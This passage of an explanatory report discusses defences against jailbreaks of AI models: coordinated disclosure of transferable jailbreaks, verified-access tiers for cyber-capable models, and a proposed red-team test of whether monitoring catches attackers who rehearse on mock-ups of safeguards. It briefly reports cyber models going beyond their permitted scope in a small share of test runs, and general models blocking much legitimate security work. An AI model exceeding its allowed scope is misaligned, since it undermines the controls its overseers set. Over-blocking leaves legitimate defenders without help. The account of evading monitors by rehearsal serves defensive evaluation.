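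Sharing discoveries matters especially for rehearsed attacks, because a jailbreak that transfers may work on several companies' services. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker uses the same jailbreak on four services, and each provider has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovering it in a given month. If all four share what they find, each provider's chance of learning about the jailbreak that month rises from 10 per cent to 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent.

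Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have an agreement to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but how much they use it is not public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, assess them by common rules and alert every affected company at once. Computer security has had such an organisation, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026, is an early attempt to bring this approach to AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes it as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations.

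Sharing jailbreaks also has risks. Each additional person who holds a working jailbreak could leak it or use it, and the companies slowest to fix the problem would be exposed for longest. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary. They propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but be free to describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set waiting period has passed.

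### Keeping the most dangerous capabilities for verified users

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if the account that uses it can't reach the most dangerous capabilities. Greenblatt proposed a restricted service for biology, and companies have since created such services for cybersecurity. OpenAI began a pilot in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

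Anthropic has a similar programme with three levels of access, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Its generally available models, including Claude Opus 5.5, block most cybersecurity work, even though much of it is legitimate. Security professionals who qualify face less blocking on those models and can also use Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic doesn't list as generally available.

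If ordinary and verified customers use the same model with different filters, an ordinary customer who rehearses a jailbreak offline and defeats the stricter filters may get everything a verified customer gets. A jailbreak can't give an ordinary customer capabilities that exist only in a separate model their account can't use.

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained from GPT-6 Astra for authorised security research, to selected customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI claims that the model outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. So a perfect jailbreak of Astra could give an attacker a great deal, but less than GPT-6 Cyber offers.

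International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests to the model must come from approved networks by default, so a stolen access key would often be useless on its own. OpenAI also checks the model's behaviour against the customer's permissions. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, adds that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions.

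There is little public evidence of how well these programmes keep attackers out. OpenAI has tested whether its models stay within their permitted scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond that scope in 0.07 per cent of runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These tests do not measure whether a malicious person can pass the programmes' checks. A dishonest employee of an approved company, or someone who takes over the company's systems, could also misuse the access.

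Verification can leave honest defenders with weaker tools than attackers. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel disadvantaged by the limits on a lower tier of OpenAI's programme, since attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Small organisations may also find it harder to qualify than large ones. Cybersecurity programmes also don't address a patient attacker who wants help with biology.

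### Testing whether monitoring catches people who rehearse

A provider that claims its monitoring will catch attackers should be able to show this for attackers who have practised. Neither a transfer rate nor a price does so. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,000 is an estimate of what it costs to find a jailbreak, not of the chance that anyone would notice the search. An evaluator could measure that chance directly, using a stricter version of Greenblatt's red-team test:

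1. Choose the harm, the number of answers it requires, and the share of innocent accounts that the provider may wrongly flag. Without a limit on false alarms, a provider could pass by flagging everyone.
2. Give several red teams private mock-ups of the service, built from open-weight models and imitations of the safeguards, with a few weeks to practise on them. Tell the teams whatever a determined outsider could learn about the real system.
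3. Cap each team's attempts on the real service. Every query counts, including one that only checks whether a single classifier can be fooled.
4. Record flags in both the search phase and the use phase, and stop a team when the provider would have banned it. The staff who review accounts shouldn't know which ones belong to the test.
5. Report the share of teams detected before they obtained the answers they needed. Run the same test with teams that have no mock-ups, to measure how much difference rehearsal makes.

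The experiment by McKenzie and colleagues already resembles the second step. But under the third step, their checks against the target's separate classifiers would use up some of the permitted attempts and could be flagged.

In an invented example, a provider claims that it catches 95 per cent of attackers who need 30 answers about a biological weapon, while wrongly flagging no more than one innocent account in 1,000. An evaluator recruits 40 teams, gives half of them mock-ups, and allows each team 200 queries on the real service.

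| Invented result | 20 teams without mock-ups | 20 teams with mock-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in the search phase | 17 | 4 |
| Detected in the use phase, before the 30th answer | 2 | 8 |
| Ran out of queries in the search phase, undetected | 1 | 3 |
| Obtained all 30 answers undetected | 0 | 5 |
| Chance of detection | 95% | 60% |

The provider's claim is accurate for attackers who search on the service, but its monitoring detects only 60 per cent of those who rehearse. In the search phase alone, it flagged 20 per cent of the rehearsed teams. That figure understates overall detection, but it is the right one to use if one answer is enough to cause the harm. All 13 rehearsed teams that reached the use phase had a working jailbreak, so detecting eight of them then would have been too late to stop the first answer.

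Twenty teams also give an imprecise result. With 12 detected out of 20, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true chance of detection runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Even if the provider had caught all 20, the evaluator could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance was above about 86 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it was above 99 per cent, the provider would have to catch all of 299 teams.

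Few evaluators could recruit that many skilled teams. A provider that wants to claim a very high chance of detection will therefore have to estimate it from the catch rate per query, which requires assumptions about how often queries built on the same jailbreak go undetected together. The red teams can help test those assumptions.
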